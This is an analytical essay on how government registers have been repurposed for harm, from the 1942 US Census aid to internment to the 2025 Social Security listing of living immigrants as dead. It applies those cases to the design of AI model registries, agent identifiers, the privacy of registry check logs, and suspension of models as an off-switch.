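A statistics office can do harm without giving out any names. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry, using the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it produced figures for the military by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. In late February it sent one of its most senior technical staff to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment of Japanese Americans. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block.

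Seltzer and Anderson call such figures mesodata, meaning statistics for areas small enough that people in the field can act on the numbers. A soldier who knows that eleven Japanese Americans live on a block can find them by going door to door.

Census answers were confidential by law, but Congress set that protection aside in 1942, as it had during the First World War. Before the bill was introduced, the bureau's director had indicated that he would help defence officials check information on individuals. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the bureau had released names, but in 2007 they published documents showing that in 1943 it had given the Treasury Department the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

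### Living people recorded as dead

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration repurposed its list of deaths by adding about 6,300 living immigrants to it at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. An official said the immigrants were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, but the administration gave no evidence, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration*. The aim was to push them to leave the country, according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

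A death entry has wide effects because many organizations act on it, including other federal agencies, banks and credit bureaus, as Senator Hirono's office (2025) explained in a letter of protest. Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior executive at the agency, says that a living person marked as dead immediately loses the use of bank accounts and credit cards, stops receiving benefits and can't legally work. CBS News reported that officials had entered false dates of death and renamed the list the "ineligible master file". A month earlier, the agency had described correcting a mistaken death entry as "long and challenging".

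By 18 April nearly three dozen of the immigrants, or about one in 180, had gone to a Social Security office, proved they were alive and had their records restored. In early June the agency reversed the rest of the death entries. It then listed the same people as "unverified" in the system that banks use to check Social Security numbers, so some of the harm may have continued.

In June 2026 Schofield, who had since retired, disclosed that Homeland Security had sent a second list, of 2.7 million people. He alleges that a member of DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, said the aim was to make life so difficult that these people would either leave the country or go for help to a Social Security office, where staff would send them on to be detained. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published his account. A week later Social Security's commissioner told Congress that the plan had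 not materialized (FedScoop, 2026).

Courts have ruled on who may see Social Security data and whether the government may pool it with other records, but none appears to have ruled on the death entries themselves.

A federal court in Maryland restricted DOGE's use of the records in April 2025, and the Supreme Court put that order on hold in June, according to Mealey's *En Banc 4th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Suit Over DOGE Access* (2026). The full appeals court cancelled the order on 10 April 2026 because the groups suing hadn't shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) explains. The case continues, and on 26 June the trial judge, Hollander, refused a government request to rescind or pause an order she had made on 14 April (*AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, 2026).

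The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) database was originally meant to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. The Trump administration expanded it to look for non-citizens on voter rolls. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government could no longer use the expanded version, because Congress had forbidden it to centralize Americans' personal data (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). By mid-July another judge was ordering the government to ignore that ruling, according to Mares and von Spakovsky (2026), in *Another activist federal judge ignores federal law to ensure aliens can vote*.

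### Reuse that helps people

Most repurposing does no harm, and some of it saves lives. Anders Hviid and colleagues linked Danish vaccination, psychiatric and population records for 657,461 children and reported in 2019 that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella did not raise the risk of autism. They didn't have to contact the families. The study needed the population register to show which children had died or emigrated and so could no longer be diagnosed in Denmark.

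Censuses taken from registers, like Denmark's, are another good reuse. Residents don't have to fill in a form, and statisticians can produce figures for small areas much more often than every ten years.

Even lists drawn up for a terrible purpose can be useful later. Croes and Tammes could calculate local survival rates only because many Dutch municipalities had kept copies of the lists they sent to the German police. Prosecutors of human rights abuses have also relied on population data.

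In all these cases the user learns about a group, and nothing happens to an individual because of what her record contains. This is a good test for which reuses to allow, but it isn't sufficient, because the block maps of 1942 also described groups. A researcher's table also needs a minimum size for each area or category.

### What makes a register easy to misuse

Four conditions recur in the harmful cases: a field that singles out certain people, a reliable way to find them, a central copy of the register, and a change in who holds power or in what those in power want.

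| Case | Field that marked people out | How officials could find or affect them | Central copy | Change of power or aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1941–42 | Religion, then Jewish grandparents | Current address and marked identity card | Card index of Jews | German occupation |
| United States, 1942 | Race | Number living on each block | Census Bureau's files | War with Japan |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Hutu or Tutsi | Local register and identity card | Yearly lists sent to the capital | Colonial rulers changed sides in 1959; independence in 1962 |
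| United States, 2025 | None in the death list; another department chose the names | Social Security number | One list used by banks and agencies | New administration |

In Rwanda, the ethnicity field in the population register outlasted the policy that created it. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials used the register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, mainly to favour the Tutsi. They switched their support to the Hutu in 1959. The independent government kept the register and the identity cards, and in 1994 the organizers of the genocide used the register to help plan and carry out the killing of Tutsi.

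### How well safeguards work

Collecting less is the most dependable safeguard, because nobody can misuse information that was never recorded. After the war the Dutch removed religion from both the census and the population registers. But some minority groups in Britain and the United States want more detailed categories, because they need the figures to show discrimination. It is also hard to predict which fields will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes targeted people for living in a city or being able to read.

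Leaving a field out of a register also protects people less when its records share an identifier with another database. In 2025 the death list did not record immigration status, but Homeland Security had that information, and Social Security numbers linked the two sets of records. In 1941 the Germans made people supply the information missing from the register.

Dividing the Dutch registers among 1,050 town halls protected people less than one might expect, because the mayors all worked to the same rules and Lentz could write to every one of them. Separation only protects people if a keeper can refuse. Seltzer and Anderson describe a stronger form of separation in a survey whose researchers kept the answers in one file and the names in another. The file linking the two was in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts.

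How a register is used also depends on the character of the people who keep it. Lentz made the registration of Jews work better than the Germans' own plan would have. Seltzer and Anderson think officials like him acted more from professional zeal and opportunism than from ideology. At the Social Security Administration, Schofield says he refused to mark living people as dead, and the agency dismissed another senior executive who had objected. The agency still went ahead with the first list.

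Legal limits work in ordinary times, but governments can suspend them in a crisis, as Congress did in 1942. Enforcing them in court can also be slow. The records of the immigrants marked as dead were restored within about two months because the agency reversed its decision, while the lawsuit over access to the data was still running more than a year after it began. But the law gave officials grounds to object, and according to Schofield, the agency's lawyers advised that the plan was illegal.

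Deletion works if it happens early and reaches every copy. When Italian forces left Athens in 1943, they destroyed the lists of Jewish residents. The Germans asked the community for new lists, but the rabbi refused, so the Germans had to order Jews to register again in person. Deportations from Athens began in March 1944. Destroying the lists gave people some time to hide.

Copies usually make a register hard to destroy. Tammes writes that a British air raid in 1944 destroyed most of the Dutch registration forms, while Croes and the Arolsen Archives say they were destroyed after the liberation. Either way, the copies in the town halls survived.

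### What a model registry holds

An entry for an AI model contains little information about private individuals. Its sensitive fields hold trade secrets and safety findings, and other agencies would have reasons to want both.

Suppose a developer reports to the registrar that, in tests, its model gave useful advice on making a dangerous virus. A health agency would want to know so it could prepare. An intelligence service might be more interested in using the model. A copyright regulator would ignore the finding but would want the list of training data. A rival developer that hired one of the registrar's officials would learn what to avoid or copy.

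Some of this sharing is intended. Hadfield hopes that risks found by the registry will prompt other agencies to make rules, and New York's law lets its office pass incident reports to other government bodies. A registry would be of little use if it couldn't report dangers to the people able to deal with them.

But a developer who expects a report to be shared will write less in it or run fewer tests. China got a more complete count in 2010 after promising not to use census answers as a basis for fines, and an AI registrar would probably get franker reports if she made a similar promise and kept it. She could pass on the finding about the virus without the training data or the model's design, and record who received it and why, so that the developer can learn of the transfer and object to it.

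A new government that wanted to control what chatbots say about it would find the developers, their contacts and their products already listed in a model registry. Without any added fields, a registry built for safety could become a tool for managing public opinion, as China's seems to be.

### Agent identifiers and surveillance

A registry of agents used by individuals is much closer to a population register, because each entry is linked to a person. The entry itself would reveal little. Estonia's planned register would link Mari to her agent code, and the population register already holds more about her than that.

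The record of who checked the code could reveal a lot. Suppose that every organization that deals with Mari's agent first asks the registry whether its code is valid. On one day the registry might log the following:

| Time | Who checks the code | What somebody reading the log might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | A cancer clinic | Mari or a relative may be ill |
| 09:30 | Her bank | She is moving money |
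| 12:40 | A divorce lawyer | Her marriage may be in trouble |
| 19:10 | A political party | She may be going to its meeting |

The registrar could learn all this without seeing any messages. At 40 checks a day, the log would contain 14,600 lines about Mari in a year. The payment and login records that could serve as signs of life would reveal similar things.

Critics of agent IDs also worry that if an ID is supposed to certify that an agent is safe, the issuer may need to know the agent's instructions and the data it works from. For a personal assistant, that could include its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The issuer would quite likely be a government, and most people don't live under governments they could safely trust with this information.

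In an older example, an identifier made for counting became a tool of control. In 1884 US officials took a census of the San Carlos reservation in Arizona and gave Native Americans there numbered brass tags, which the men had to wear at all times. An officer looking for deer poachers later lined up a whole band, walked past without a word, and picked out the men he wanted by reading their tags.

Some critics would require public IDs only for agents run by companies and governments, and let personal agents stay private unless a court orders disclosure. Estonia's government has chosen to start with personal agents instead. Starting with companies and governments is better for privacy, but a blanket exemption for personal agents would help fraudsters, who could claim that their agents were personal.

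Better design can remove much of the log. The registrar could publish a daily list of cancelled codes, and the clinic could check Mari's code against its own copy, so the registrar would never learn of the visit. The agent could also use a different code with each organization, which would stop the clinic and the lawyer from combining their records. Only the registrar could then connect the codes to Mari, and the law could require a court order before it did so.

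These designs don't stop a government from changing the rules later. They would also make it harder for an investigator to see that the same agent had cheated forty shops, and a daily list would let a cancelled agent keep trading for up to a day.

### Revocation as an off-switch

Buyers would have to check the registry, so suspending a model's entry would quickly end its commercial use, which Hadfield counts as a benefit. In her example, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for, and the registrar could suspend the models at risk while somebody examines them. An agent could also lose its registration for breaking the law or failing to meet training standards. To make suspensions take effect quickly, she suggests that buyers' software might check a model's status every time it uses the model.

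There is a good case for letting officials use a registry to suspend an AI agent before a court rules. An agent that places one fraudulent order a minute places more than 20,000 in a fortnight, and court cases often take longer than that. Officials can suspend an agent without finding or seizing the computers it runs on, which may be abroad. If they suspend a company wrongly, a court can order the government to repay the company's losses. Developers who know that their agents can be suspended also have a reason to be careful.

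The death entries of 2025 worked the same way, and they are the best argument against such uses. Banks and employers acted on the list automatically, so one decision took effect everywhere at once. Officials didn't have to prove their reasons to anyone first. The people affected had to discover what had happened and then travel to an office to undo it.

The parallel is arguably unfair to Hadfield, because a false date of death is a lie in a register meant to record facts, whereas a suspension is openly the registrar's decision. A model also has no livelihood to lose, but suspending it could hurt the people who depend on it. A widely used model might handle a hospital's appointments and the accounts of thousands of small firms. If it were suspended, its developer could afford lawyers, while those firms would have to find a replacement by the next morning.

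A personal agent is closer to the human case. If Mari lost her agent code today, she could still log in and file her own taxes. If banks and public offices came to deal mainly with agents, losing the code would begin to resemble losing a Social Security number. The registrar could limit the damage by suspending one mandate, such as the agent's permission to make payments, while leaving Mari's code active.

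A switch can also do harm without anyone using it. An official who dislikes a developer's politics, or wants a discount for the government, could threaten the developer just by mentioning that its registration is under review, and the registry would not record the threat. The switch would have the least effect on criminals who never registered and people running downloaded copies of an open model, so the first developers it stopped would be those who had complied.

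Hadfield raises the technical question of how buyers would verify an entry, but she doesn't say who could order a suspension, how long it could last or how an owner could contest it. The Social Security case suggests that these details matter more than the technology. A suspension could expire after two weeks unless a court extended it, so the government would have to go to court instead of the owner. The entry could show the date, the reason and the responsible official. Hospitals and similar users could have a few days to change models, unless the danger required an immediate suspension.

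The registrar would also have to choose between speed and privacy. A check at every use could stop a model within seconds, but it would create the kind of log that makes agent identifiers dangerous. A daily list would avoid creating that log, but stopping a model would take longer. A reasonable compromise is to require live checks for a few risky actions, such as opening a bank account, and to use the daily list for everything else.

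Reinstatement needs as much care as suspension. The immigrants whom the agency stopped listing as dead in June 2025 were still "unverified" when a bank looked them up. A developer suspended by mistake could have the same trouble after reinstatement, because buyers who had blocked its model might never check the entry again. The registrar would have to notify everyone who had received notice of the suspension that it was over.
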